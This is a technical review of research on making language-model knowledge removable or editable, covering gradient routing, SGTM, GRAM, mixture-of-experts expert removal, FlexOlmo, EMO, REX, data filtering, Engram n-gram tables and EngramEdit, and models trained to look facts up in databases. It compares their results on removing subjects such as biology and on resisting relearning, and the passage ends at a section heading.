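Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error on the current text. Normally, any text can change any weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed multiplying gradients by a mask that depends on the text. At a chosen point in the network, they replace the activity *a* with

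*a*′ = *m a* + (1 − *m*) stop(*a*)

where stop(*a*) has the same value as *a* but passes no gradient back. The two terms always add up to *a*, so the model's output stays the same. Only the fraction *m* of the gradient passes back through this point. If *m* is 0, the current text can't change the weights that produced *a* by this path.

In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a transformer with 303 million parameters. Whenever the next word was "California", they let the gradient pass through only one number in the hidden state in layers 6 to 18. After training, that number was most closely associated with "California", but also with "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the restriction had never applied to those words. They call this effect absorption, meaning that routing a narrow set of examples to one place draws related knowledge there too. Absorption matters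 because labels always miss some of the relevant text. If they caught all of it, a developer could delete that text before training instead.

One experiment used routing to remove knowledge from a small model trained on children's stories. The knowledge to be removed came from stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, about 20% of the data. The researchers added new neurons to some layers and trained the model from scratch. On selected tokens in the forest stories, they lowered the learning rate of the original neurons so that mainly the new ones learned. They then deleted the new neurons and fine-tuned the model very briefly on the other stories to repair the damage. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, this removed the knowledge better than every method they compared it with, including training without the labelled stories.

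### Selective Gradient Masking step by step

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). It uses an ordinary transformer. In every layer, the developer designates a few attention heads and MLP neurons as forget weights, and all the other weights are retain weights. A classifier then sorts the training text into three groups, which the training program treats differently:

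| Training text | Forward pass (prediction) | Backward pass (gradients) | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "forget" | All weights active | Retain weights' gradients set to zero | Forget weights |
| Labelled "retain" | Forget weights set to zero | Normal | Retain weights |
| Unlabelled | All weights active | Normal | Both |

After training, the developer sets the forget weights to zero permanently.

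The mask on the backward pass prevents labelled forget text from updating the retain weights. The mask on the forward pass trains the model without its forget weights, so it depends on them less when they are removed. The unlabelled group contains text the classifier was unsure about and any forget text it missed.

SGTM masks the gradients of the weights, whereas Cloud and colleagues masked gradients at activations. Masking the gradient at an MLP's hidden activations doesn't stop updates to its second matrix, because those updates depend on the activations entering the matrix and the error at its output. Forget text can therefore still change the whole matrix. Masking at activations also cuts off gradients that earlier layers need, which slows learning. In a later comparison, the older method ended training with about the same losses that a model trained on filtered data had reached a fifth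 of the way through its training.

### Removing Spanish, then biology

In the first test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on 1.2 billion tokens of simple stories, in English and in Spanish translation, and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. They set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer as forget weights, then hid the labels of some Spanish stories to imitate a classifier's mistakes.

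SGTM removed knowledge of Spanish almost as well as training without any Spanish, when 1% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Filtering that missed the same 1% removed noticeably less. However, the SGTM model's English was slightly worse, about equal to the filtered model's after 80% of its training.

In a second, more realistic test, the researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, the topic of 3.7% of the tokens. They identified biology articles with Wikipedia's own topic classifier, which mislabels some articles. For comparison, a weak filter removed only the biology articles from the training data, and a strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

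Differences in loss are hard to interpret, so the researchers converted each loss into compute. They trained ordinary models of four sizes to find how loss falls as compute grows, then calculated how much less compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. A 99% penalty on biology means that an ordinary model would reach the same biology loss with 1% of the compute.

| Knowledge tested | SGTM | Weak filter | Strict filter |
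|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General | 5% | −10% | −15% |

The filters have negative penalties on general knowledge because their models spent the compute saved on biology on other articles.

SGTM has a small penalty on general knowledge, which Shilov and colleagues put at 5% in some places and 6% in others. Both figures describe the same measurement, and the paper doesn't explain the difference, which may come from rounding. For example, a model that only matched an ordinary one trained with 94.7% of the compute would have a shortfall of 5.3%, which rounds to 5%, but it would need 5.6% more compute to catch up, which rounds to 6%.

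The 38% penalty on neighboring subjects is more serious. SGTM preserved more medicine and chemistry than strict filtering, but much less than weak filtering. Its trade-off was still better than either filter's, because it had a higher biology loss at the same loss on other subjects. A developer who mainly wants to keep a model good at medicine might still prefer the weak filter.

SGTM also didn't move all of the biology into the forget weights. The model already had an 85% penalty on biology before the researchers zeroed those weights, so it had never learned much of the knowledge that was supposedly removed. The forget weights made up less than 2% of the model, and labelled biology text could change nothing else. A looser version had more forget neurons and let biology text change some shared weights. Its penalty was 30% before removal and 88% after, somewhat below the penalty from filtering.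 A developer who wants a full version for trusted users and a safe one for everybody else has to compromise between keeping biology in the first and removing it from the second.

### What it costs to relearn the biology

Shilov and colleagues tested whether the biology knowledge was really gone by fine-tuning each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of a model trained on all the data. This took 13 million biology tokens after RMU, the unlearning method that redirects a layer's activity. It took 85 million after weak filtering and 92 million after either strict filtering or SGTM.

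The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology. Restoring the knowledge took about two-thirds as much biology text after SGTM, and about a tenth as much after RMU. This is strong evidence that RMU left most of the knowledge in the weights and SGTM did not.

SGTM's small lead over weak filtering is less meaningful. The SGTM model was slightly worse at everything, so it may have been slower to learn anything. When the researchers compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at a similar level of general knowledge, SGTM and weak filtering took about the same number of steps to relearn biology. SGTM's biology loss also fell faster at first, which suggests that SGTM had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

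### Where unlabelled text goes

SGTM does not mask unlabelled text, so biology articles that the labelling missed can change any weight. Absorption should limit the damage, because once the forget weights specialize in biology, they contribute most to predictions about it, so later unlabelled biology text mainly adjusts them.

Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in a bilingual model by turning off the masks and measuring how strongly Spanish and English text would change each group of weights, relative to the weights' size. Spanish text would have changed the forget weights much more than English text, as expected if absorption occurs. But the retain weights would have changed only slightly more on English than on Spanish, so gradient size alone doesn't explain why so little Spanish remained.

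They also measured leakage, the amount that unlabelled forget text teaches the retain weights. For each SGTM model, they found how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to reach the same Spanish loss, then divided by the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens:

leakage = equivalent tokens in ordinary training / unlabelled forget tokens

In one run, an SGTM model's training data included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, but its loss on Spanish matched that of an ordinary model trained with 965,000. Its leakage, the ratio of the second number to the first, was therefore about 0.7%. Filtering always has 100% leakage, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

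Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. At the largest size, it stayed between 0.5% and 2% even when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. These figures may be too low, because zeroing weights can make a model assign extremely low probabilities to some words, which raises its loss even if it still has the knowledge. The researchers corrected for this in their main tests by adjusting the probabilities after removal, but not when they measured leakage.

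### GRAM, with one module for each category

SGTM produces one model with one removable category. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several categories with gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). They add a few small MLPs, or modules, beside the main MLP in every layer of a dense transformer. The layer's output is

*h*_out = *E*₁(*h*_in) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*_in) + … + *m*_N *E*_N(*h*_in)

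where *E*₁ is the main MLP, the others are modules for particular categories, and each *m* is 1 or 0. There is no router. An operator switches modules on or off for each user, so four modules allow 16 combinations from a single model.

During training, a batch of virology text activates the main MLP and the virology module. It always updates the module, and it updates the shared weights with a set probability (50% in the main experiment), which deliberately lets some virology knowledge into them. General text always updates the shared weights and sometimes activates a random module, so that the model works with different combinations of active modules. In tests on simple stories, raising the probability that a module's text also updates the shared weights from 0 to 1 made the model better at the categories it was supposed to keep, but also at those it was supposed to lose.

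Roland and colleagues used those stories to compare GRAM with separate models trained on filtered data. They treated four story topics, such as alien encounters, as removable categories. The table gives compute ratios, where 1 means the model is as good as an ordinary model trained on everything. The last column gives the result after a little fine-tuning on the removed topics.

| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics, fine-tuned |
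|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA added to a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

After general training, LoRA adds small matrices for each topic and trains them. MaxEnt pushes a finished model toward random guesses on the data it is meant to forget. DEMix gives each category its own full-sized MLP and has no main MLP.

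GRAM's results were very close to those of filtering. Neither method brought performance on the removed topics near zero, because predicting a story about aliens mostly requires knowing ordinary English.

The main experiment used 800-million-parameter models and four categories that were more realistic: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in the programming language Lisp. Each category had about 40 million tokens, and together they made up 1% of the training data. GRAM and LoRA again closely matched filtering, while fine-tuning reversed most of MaxEnt's effect.

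GRAM needs less compute and storage than filtering. A developer who filters must train and store five models to offer one version with none of the four categories and one version with each. GRAM needs a single training run, which takes the same compute as training an ordinary model. Each active module adds 10% to the size of the MLPs, up to 40% with all four. LoRA needs similarly few resources, but its results generally worsened when the researchers switched on several categories at once, while GRAM's remained stable.

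The researchers then compared GRAM, LoRA and filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, the gap between filtered and ordinary models widened on removed categories, and GRAM followed the same trend. This makes sense if larger models get more of their skill in a subject from text about it and less from general English. The two largest sizes had only one run each. GRAM's unusually good score on retained virology at 5 billion parameters came from a change in how they combined gradients, so it isn't evidence of a benefit from size.

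GRAM was much better than filtering at removing knowledge when half of the training text had no labels. The compute ratio on removed categories was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering and LoRA, both of which treated the unlabelled text as general. General ability was slightly lower with GRAM, at 0.96 compared with 0.99 for filtering. However, the researchers had to shrink GRAM's modules to about an eighth of their usual relative size to get this result.

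GRAM's relearning test was also much easier to pass than SGTM's. The fine-tuning data for each category was about half a million tokens, or 1.3% of what the 800-million-parameter models had originally seen. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that a better-equipped attacker could probably restore some of the knowledge, as they could in a filtered model.

### Does removing an expert remove its knowledge?

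An ordinary MoE model already consists of separate parts, but deleting the expert that handles a dangerous subject may achieve little. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) tested the removal of experts from OLMoE, which uses eight experts per token in each layer. Removing seven of the eight at one of the early or middle layers tested raised the average loss by less than 0.083 nats, a small amount, whereas removing only two in the last layer raised it by 0.155. Other layers can evidently make up for most of what an early expert contributes, so knowledge of the subject would probably survive the expert's removal.

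Individual neurons may be a better unit to remove. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) ranks neurons in MoE models by their importance to a subject. Removing the top-ranked neurons greatly reduced scores on that subject, while removing the same number of unimportant ones did little harm. This shows that the subject depends on those neurons, but some of them are also used for other subjects, so it doesn't show that a developer can remove one subject without affecting others.

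In FlexOlmo, the separation comes from training. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, designed it so that organizations could contribute to a model without sharing their data. It works as follows:

1. Train a dense model on public text. Theirs had 7 billion parameters and saw 1 trillion tokens.
2. Give a copy to each data owner, who adds a second expert beside the public one in every layer. The owner trains only the new expert and its router vector on private data, with everything else frozen.
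3. Combine the experts and their router vectors into one MoE model, without training them together.

Training on the private data can change only the owner's expert and its router vector, so deleting both removes all of the data's influence. No method in the previous section can guarantee this. The guarantee is slightly weaker if the developer uses an optional last step, which tunes all the router vectors together on public documents chosen because they resemble the private ones. Skipping that step lowered the average score only slightly, from 52.4 to 51.3.

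The guarantee also depends on freezing the shared weights. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) builds an MoE model from separately trained models and averages their attention layers. Removing an expert leaves its share of that average behind, so perfect unlearning also requires recalculating the average.

Even completely removing a dataset from a model may leave the knowledge it contained, because the model may have learned it from other data too. When Shi and colleagues removed the expert trained on news, the model got worse at writing news, with little effect on other tasks. However, the public model, which had never seen that news collection, already scored 76.0 on news writing, compared with 80.7 for the complete model, so deleting the news expert could remove only a small part of the skill. In mathematics, the public model scored 8.2 and the complete model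 48.5, so most of that ability came from the private collections. It did not necessarily come from the mathematics expert alone, since adding the expert trained on educational text also raised the public model's mathematics score, to 13.6.

So FlexOlmo suits a publisher who wants to withdraw an archive better than a developer who wants a model to know nothing about pathogens. The model may also reproduce private text while the expert is present. Given the first 32 tokens of documents from the mathematics collection, FlexOlmo closely reproduced 0.7% of the documents within ten attempts. The public model reproduced 0.1%, and the mathematics expert on its own reproduced 1.6%.

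### Expert groups that form during training

FlexOlmo needs a separate collection of text for each expert. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) lets groups of experts form without subject labels. It relies on each document usually being about one subject. For each training document, the router averages its scores for the experts over all the tokens and uses the result to select a pool of experts. Every token in the document can be routed only to experts in that pool. The pool's size varies randomly between documents so that groups of many sizes learn to work without the other experts.

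EMO has 14 billion parameters and 128 experts, and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. A standard mixture-of-experts model with the same architecture and training data performed about equally well when no experts were removed from either model. EMO's experts specialized in subjects such as health or US politics, while the standard model's experts specialized in features such as prepositions and proper names.

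The researchers then kept only the experts most relevant to a subject. With a quarter of the experts left, EMO's scores in that subject fell by about 1 percentage point, compared with 10 for the standard model. With an eighth left, the drops were 3 and 15 points.

These results show that a small group of experts is enough for a subject, but removing the subject requires that the remaining experts are not enough. The model might answer biology questions well with a quarter of its experts and nearly as well with the other three-quarters. Every subject also shares EMO's attention layers and an expert that is always active. Wang and colleagues suggest, as a future direction, switching off groups for risky biomedical knowledge or adult content. The missing experiment is to delete the biology group, test the model on biology and everything else, and then measure how quickly fine-tuning restores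 the biology knowledge.

### Moving knowledge out of a finished MoE model

These methods all have to begin before the model learns the unwanted knowledge. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapts them to MoE models that have already finished pretraining. Its method, REX, copies the experts that hazardous text activates much more often than general text does, and weakens the originals. It then continues training with masks like those in SGTM, so that hazardous text updates only the new experts and general text updates only the old ones. Extra loss terms train the router to send the two kinds of text to different experts. The developer then deletes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU to remove the hazardous knowledge that remains.

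In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, deleting the new experts lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions by 48.4 points and changed MMLU accuracy by less than 3 points. Jin and colleagues also measured how accuracy on the biology questions changed during 250 million tokens of standard fine-tuning. It rose from 44.1% to 78.3% in the model treated with RMU, the best of the nine unlearning methods they compared, and from 32.4% to 42.8% in the model treated with REX. The original model scored 83.2%.

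The earlier MoE studies lacked this kind of relearning result, but the comparison favors REX because Jin and colleagues put the new experts back before fine-tuning and delete them again afterwards. Hazardous knowledge that returns can therefore collect in experts that will be deleted. This procedure protects a developer who wants to continue training a model before release. An outsider who downloads the public version would fine-tune it without those experts, and the knowledge might return faster.

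### Filtering the training data instead

The obvious alternative is filtering the training data to exclude the chosen knowledge. Filtering needs no special training method, and an attacker can't restore knowledge that a model never had. SGTM and GRAM count as successes largely because their results come close to those of filtering.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) found that filtering withstands fine-tuning better than unlearning does, but filtering's weakness is the classifier. Catching 98% of hazardous biology text in that study meant lowering the classifier's precision to 44%, so more than half of the text it flagged was harmless. Filtering removed over 8% of the training data. SGTM and GRAM have their clearest advantage when a poor classifier would force a developer to either lose useful text or let some hazardous text through. If the labels are nearly perfect and the developer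 is releasing only one version of the model, filtering is simpler and at least as good.

A recent commercial case is harder to learn from. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of a model whose weights it planned to publish. The company says it reduced the model's hacking skills. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the new model has the same base as its predecessor and differs mainly in its post-training. If so, Moonshot probably filtered only the data for the later stages of training, and anything the base model had learned about hacking stayed in the weights. Hacking ability may also grow with general programming skill, and filtering out cyberattack text would not prevent that.

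### Limits that all these methods share

A developer has to choose the categories before training. That is feasible for virology, but not for information about a private person who asks for deletion two years later, or for a danger that nobody has foreseen. GRAM worked with 20 story topics, although removal became somewhat weaker as the number of topics grew. Roland and colleagues also mention concurrent work by Ghosal and colleagues that isolates many individual facts, at a single model size, but none of these methods helps with correcting a fact.

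Some subjects also overlap too much to separate. Vaccine research and weapons research share much of their virology, so a module that contains one will contain a lot of the other.

The models in the most careful tests are small. SGTM's largest had 254 million parameters, too few to give meaningful results on WMDP, so Shilov and colleagues had to use loss as a stand-in for dangerous ability. GRAM reached 5 billion parameters but also relied on loss. Neither study tested whether the separation lasts when a developer trains the model to follow instructions. REX used much larger models and measured performance on WMDP, but it starts from a model that already has the knowledge.

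These methods change only the weights, so a model without virology knowledge can still read and use a virology paper that a user pastes in. O'Brien and colleagues found this weakness in models trained on filtered data, and Shilov and colleagues expect the same of SGTM. An AI agent that can search the web could find such papers without a user's help.

### Architecture or training?

Most of the benefit comes from how the models are trained rather than from their architecture. SGTM uses a standard transformer and changes only which text can update which weights. EMO has the same architecture as its standard counterpart, but only EMO's experts work well in small groups. Shi and colleagues found that training FlexOlmo's experts without the frozen public expert beside them lowered the average score of a smaller version of the model from about 47 to 39.

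Roland and colleagues used models with 100 million parameters to test whether the type of module matters. They built GRAM with LoRA matrices instead of small MLPs, and the LoRA method with small MLPs instead of its matrices. The results depended on the training method and hardly at all on the type of module. Having separate experts therefore does little to make an MoE model's knowledge removable, unless someone trained those experts to be separable.

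The layout still sets some limits. A removable part has to be large enough to learn its subject. SGTM's was too small, so its full model was weak in biology. A removable part also needs a shared part to build on. DEMix has removable experts but no main MLP, so each expert had to learn basic English from its own small share of the stories, and the model did badly on the topics it was supposed to keep.

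## Keeping facts in lookup tables and external databases

A removable module or expert usually holds a whole subject, such as virology, which the developer must choose before training. Lookup tables and databases divide knowledge more finely. If a model fetched its facts about the Eiffel Tower from entries for that phrase, a developer could change or delete those entries at any time without changing the rest of the model. How well this works depends on how much of the model's knowledge is stored in the entries.

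### How Engram looks up a phrase

Engram, DeepSeek's version of conditional memory, stores learned vectors for n-grams, which are short sequences of tokens. Cheng and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model with 5.7 billion parameters in Engram tables, which the model reads at layers 2 and 15. When it reaches "Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower", the lookup works like this:

1. Engram merges tokens that differ only in details such as capitalization, so "The" and "the" count as the same token.
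2. It takes the two n-grams that end at the current token, "Eiffel Tower" and "the Eiffel Tower".
3. Eight hash formulas convert each n-gram into row numbers, and the model joins the 16 rows it fetches into one vector, *e*.
4. A gate compares *e* with the hidden state *h*, which already contains some context, and scales the result.

The gate and the output are

*α* = σ(norm(*h*)·norm(*W*_K *e*) / √*d*),  output = *α W*_V *e*

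where *W*_K and *W*_V are learned matrices, *d* is the length of the hidden state, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the phrase doesn't fit the context, *α* should be close to 0. A short convolution then mixes in the outputs for nearby tokens, and the model adds the result to the hidden state.

In the examples that Cheng and colleagues inspected, the gate opened at the end of names such as "Alexander the Great" and stock phrases such as "By the way". The table therefore stores common phrases in general, not only facts. It also has no separate entries for each relation, so the same rows for "Eiffel Tower" are used for questions about the tower's location, height and architect.

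### What happens when the table is switched off

Cheng and colleagues switched off the table's output in the trained model and retested the model. It kept 29% to 44% of its original scores on tests of factual knowledge, with 29% on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. It kept 81% to 93% on reading comprehension tests, where the answer is in a passage. They conclude that the table is the main store of the model's factual knowledge.

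Engram's table might mainly identify names, while the experts supply facts about them. Switching off the table would then still ruin factual recall, because the later layers would receive a poorly identified subject. An ordinary transformer needs several layers to identify what a name refers to. In an example that Cheng and colleagues take from earlier work, the hidden state at the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales" represents the country in the first three layers and Diana only by the sixth. Engram can supply a vector for "Princess of Wales" at layer 2. This seems to save the model several layers of processing, because its fifth layer most resembled about the twelfth layer of an MoE model without a table.

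The percentages also exaggerate the contrast. The model kept 93% of its score on C3, but C3 is a multiple-choice reading test, so guessing alone would earn part of that score, while it would earn almost nothing on TriviaQA. The model had also never run without its table in training, so some of the loss may come from the unfamiliar condition. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this problem, so they concentrate on the two kinds of test with the clearest results.

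Even if the table is the main store of facts, some are stored elsewhere, since the model could still answer some TriviaQA questions without it. Most of the storage capacity is also outside the table. In smaller models of fixed size, Cheng and colleagues got the best text prediction when they gave the table 20% to 25% of the parameters that are inactive for any one token, and the rest to experts.

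### Models that already have such tables

At least three large models use n-gram tables. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters in Engram tables and 552 billion in the rest of the network. DeepSeek has published the model's weights. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 51 billion parameters in its tables and 125 billion elsewhere. It is also a hybrid, with three recurrent layers for each attention layer. LongCat-Flash-Lite, from the Chinese company Meituan, has 31.4 billion of its 68.5 billion parameters in n-gram tables. It has no gate and averages the table vectors with the ordinary vector for the current token before the first layer.

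In the Qwen team's experiments, enlarging the tables kept improving text prediction, but benchmark scores stopped rising. A table's size therefore does not reliably indicate how much usable knowledge it holds.

### Editing the table instead of the network

Cai and colleagues developed EngramEdit to correct facts through the table alone. They tested it on LongCat-Flash-Lite. For each batch of edits, it works as follows:

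1. For each fact, ask the model to reword the prompt in four ways, with different words just before the subject.
2. Search for one vector, *δ*, that makes the model give the new answer in all five wordings when added to the table's output at the last subject token. As in ROME, the search penalizes changes in how the model continues a phrase such as "The Louvre is a".
3. List every n-gram of two, three or four tokens that ends at the last subject token in any of the wordings.
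4. Solve for changes to the entries of these n-grams that come as close as possible to adding up to *δ* in every wording.
5. Store the changes beside the original table, and add each one whenever exactly that n-gram appears in a text.

Step 4 minimizes

‖*AU* − *B*‖² + Σ *λ*ⱼ‖*u*ⱼ‖²

Each row of *A* represents one wording and has a 1 for every listed n-gram in it. The rows of *U* are the changes *u*ⱼ, and the rows of *B* are the desired vectors *δ*. The penalty *λ*ⱼ is larger for short or common n-grams, because more unrelated texts contain them.

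This is close to MEMIT's calculation, except that the keys are lists of ones and zeros. Two prompts have overlapping keys only if they share an n-gram, so anyone can see in advance which prompts an edit will affect. In an MLP, a developer can't predict how keys will overlap and has to measure it.

### Two wordings that share an entry

Suppose an edit changes the Louvre's location to Rome, and the two wordings are "The location of the Louvre is" and "The city that has the Louvre is". If "Louvre" is a single token and we ignore n-grams longer than three tokens, both wordings use the entry for "the Louvre", but only the first uses "of the Louvre" and only the second uses "has the Louvre".

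If *s* is the share of the desired change that goes into the common entry, and *a* and *b* are the shares that go into the other two, EngramEdit minimizes

(*s* + *a* − 1)² + (*s* + *b* − 1)² + *λ*₂*s*² + *λ*₃(*a*² + *b*²)

With the method's default settings and without the adjustment for common phrases, *λ*₂ is 0.41 and *λ*₃ is 0.11. The solution is *s* = 0.33 and *a* = *b* = 0.61. If both penalties were 0.11, the solution would be *s* = 0.64 and *a* = *b* = 0.32. The table shows how much of the change each prompt would receive.

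| Prompt ends in | Equal penalties | Larger penalty on the shorter n-gram |
|---|---|---|
| "of the Louvre" | 96% | 93% |
| "has the Louvre" | 96% | 93% |
| "see the Louvre" (a new wording) | 64% | 33% |

The larger penalty protects unrelated uses of "the Louvre", but it weakens the edit for new wordings. Generating more wordings helps because it adds more of the longer entries.

In the same example, "The architect of the Louvre" uses the same entries as "The location of the Louvre", so it receives 93% of a change meant only for the location. Later layers have to keep that change from affecting the answer about the architect. As with ROME, CounterFact's specificity test would miss this kind of damage.

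### Does the table make a better place to edit?

After 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, EngramEdit scored 99.5% on efficacy, 97.0% on generalization and 85.2% on specificity. MoEEdit, which changes the experts instead, scored 99.1%, 67.1% and 63.5% on the same model. But only EngramEdit had four extra wordings of each prompt. Cai and colleagues also ran the methods with the same wordings, and included a simpler method that fine-tunes the subject's table entries. Each cell lists efficacy, generalization and specificity in percent.

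| Method | Original prompt only | With four more wordings |
|---|---|---|
| MoEEdit (experts) | 99.1 / 67.1 / 63.5 | 80.7 / 59.8 / 66.0 |
| Fine-tuning (table) | 99.0 / 59.1 / 85.2 | 99.0 / 90.7 / 85.0 |
| EngramEdit (table) | 99.5 / 75.0 / 85.6 | 99.5 / 97.0 / 85.2 |

Both ways of editing the table kept specificity within two points of the unedited model's 86.8%, so the high specificity seems to come from the table, not from EngramEdit's calculations. The extra wordings added 22 points to EngramEdit's generalization and 32 points to simple fine-tuning's.

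These results compare places to edit within one model, so they don't show that a model with a table is easier to edit than one without. MoEEdit had much better generalization and specificity on Qwen3-30B-A3B than on LongCat, but it made half as many edits there and changed five layers, whereas Cai and colleagues let it change only one layer of LongCat. Some of its disadvantage on LongCat may therefore come from the setup. Comparing Cheng and colleagues' 27-billion-parameter models with and without Engram would be a better test of whether a table makes editing easier, because those models have the same total size and were trained on the same data in the same order.

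EngramEdit has also not been tried on a gated table. Cai and colleagues derive a version for gates like those in the DeepSeek and Qwen models, but all their experiments use LongCat. A gate might scale down an edited entry in contexts that the editor didn't anticipate.

### When an edit doesn't reach a question

Cai and colleagues checked which entries each test prompt used. About 2% of the rewordings used no entry belonging to the edited fact, and these accounted for half of all failures to generalize, which implies that roughly nine in ten of them failed. Among unrelated questions where the model had preferred the correct answer before editing, about 3% went wrong afterwards. In 92% of those cases, the prompt contained an edited n-gram, usually one belonging to a different edit.

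Conflicts between edits were rare, even after 5,000 edits. Only 433 of the 5,000 edited facts shared an entry with another edited fact, but these accounted for 48 of the 49 edits that failed on their own prompts. The model also kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks. The largest drop was on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, though each task had only 100 test examples.

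Answers to multi-hop questions depend even more on which words appear in the text. One case in MQuAKE, a benchmark for such questions, makes the football coach Fernando Santos a citizen of the United Kingdom and Emmerson Mnangagwa the British head of state. It then asks who is head of state of the country where Santos holds citizenship. The model looks up the edited entries for "United Kingdom" only when that phrase appears in the text, so it must reason in writing, rather than answer at once, to use them.

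The scores fit this explanation. When the model answered directly, EngramEdit did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning. When the model wrote out its reasoning, EngramEdit's accuracy was about 25% over 3,000 cases, compared with 8.5% for fine-tuning, the next best method. EngramEdit scored 37% on two-step questions, 20% on three-step ones and 15% on four-step ones.

Three-quarters of the cases still failed, even though a case counted as correct if the model answered any one of several versions of the question. Some of these failures may come from weak reasoning rather than weak edits. A comparison with multi-hop questions about unedited facts would help separate the two.

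### The old answer is still in the model

EngramEdit cannot remove a fact because it leaves the original table and the rest of the network unchanged. Cai and colleagues demonstrated this by disabling the stored changes for one fact at a time, on average fewer than five changes per fact. The model then stopped preferring the new answer on 5,228 of the 5,850 prompts where it had done so, and on average it favored the original answer again. When they instead disabled the same number of other changes, the model still preferred the new answer on every prompt.

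An operator can undo one edit without disturbing the others, unless two edits share an entry. This is useful for corrections, but it also means that anyone with the model's files can restore a removed fact by deleting the edit that removed it.

A developer could instead overwrite the rows of the original table. This would remove what the rows contained, but each row may serve several unrelated n-grams because of hash collisions. When Cai and colleagues fine-tuned the original rows for every token in the prompts, specificity fell to 67%, although some of that damage may come from changing entries for common phrases. The experts and attention layers might still supply the fact after its rows are erased. A relearning test after the erasure could check this, but the work on EngramEdit doesn't include one.

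### Other trainable memories

Engram is one of several designs that add a large store of learned vectors. Memory layers contain learned pairs of keys and values, and the model selects a few of them at each step. STEM stores vectors for individual tokens, and according to Cai and colleagues, its developers revise facts by replacing one token's vectors with another's. A token is a coarser unit than an n-gram. In Cai and colleagues' experiments on LongCat, also allowing edits to single-token entries lowered specificity from 85% to 75% without improving efficacy or generalization. This is only indirect evidence about STEM.

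*Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) stores rare knowledge in large banks of trainable parameters. Small models with these banks performed as well as ordinary transformers with twice as many parameters. The paper also suggests that the design could improve privacy, but the performance results are not evidence that deleting part of a bank removes a fact.

All these designs store knowledge as numbers that nobody can read directly. A developer can find the entry for "Eiffel Tower" but can't open it and see "Paris". An external database can store the fact as text.

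### Training a model to look facts up

Software can give any model access to a database, but a model that has already learned the same facts may answer from its weights. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, tried to keep the facts out of the weights from the start. Their models, called LMLMs, are small transformers of standard design. Only the training text, the training loss and the way the model generates text are different:

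1. GPT-4o marks specific facts in 1,000 documents. After some filtering, these examples train a smaller model, which marks the facts in the whole training set, about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia.
2. Each marked fact goes into a database as a triple. In the training text, a lookup request and its result appear just before the fact.
3. During training, the model learns to predict the ordinary text and the lookup request, but the loss leaves out the result.
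4. When the finished model writes a request, software searches the database for the closest match and inserts the result. The model then continues writing.

For a sentence about Napoleon's birth, the model learns to write a request for (Napoleon, birth date) and to use the date that comes back. It gets no direct training in predicting the date itself. If *M* is the set of positions occupied by lookup results, the loss is

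*L* = −Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | earlier tokens), summed over positions *t* not in *M*

The database contained 54.6 million triples. Zhao and colleagues compared each LMLM with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same articles. In the largest pair, with 382 million parameters, the LMLM scored 31.9% on FactScore and the ordinary model scored 14.0%. FactScore measures the share of statements in generated biographies that a trusted source supports. On T-REx, which asks a model to complete factual statements, the LMLM scored 58.1% and the ordinary model scored 52.0%.

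The LMLM came close to Llama 2 7B's FactScore of 34.0%. Zhao and colleagues note that the comparison is uneven because Llama 2 7B was trained on a much broader range of text than Wikipedia.

### Deleting records

Zhao and colleagues tested deletion on TOFU. They started from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, put the facts about TOFU's invented authors in the database, and then deleted the records for 5% of the data. A statistical test found no significant difference between the resulting model and TOFU's comparison model. General performance did not fall, whereas unlearning with NPO reduced it somewhat.

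Passing this test doesn't prove that nothing remains, because a statistical test can miss a small difference. The model's loss on the lookup results stayed high during TOFU training, which is further evidence that it hadn't memorized them. But TOFU suits this method unusually well. The authors in TOFU are invented, so the model couldn't have learned about them earlier, and the researchers knew exactly which records to delete. Information about a real person would probably appear in many documents, often in sentences that nobody had marked.

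### How this differs from ordinary retrieval

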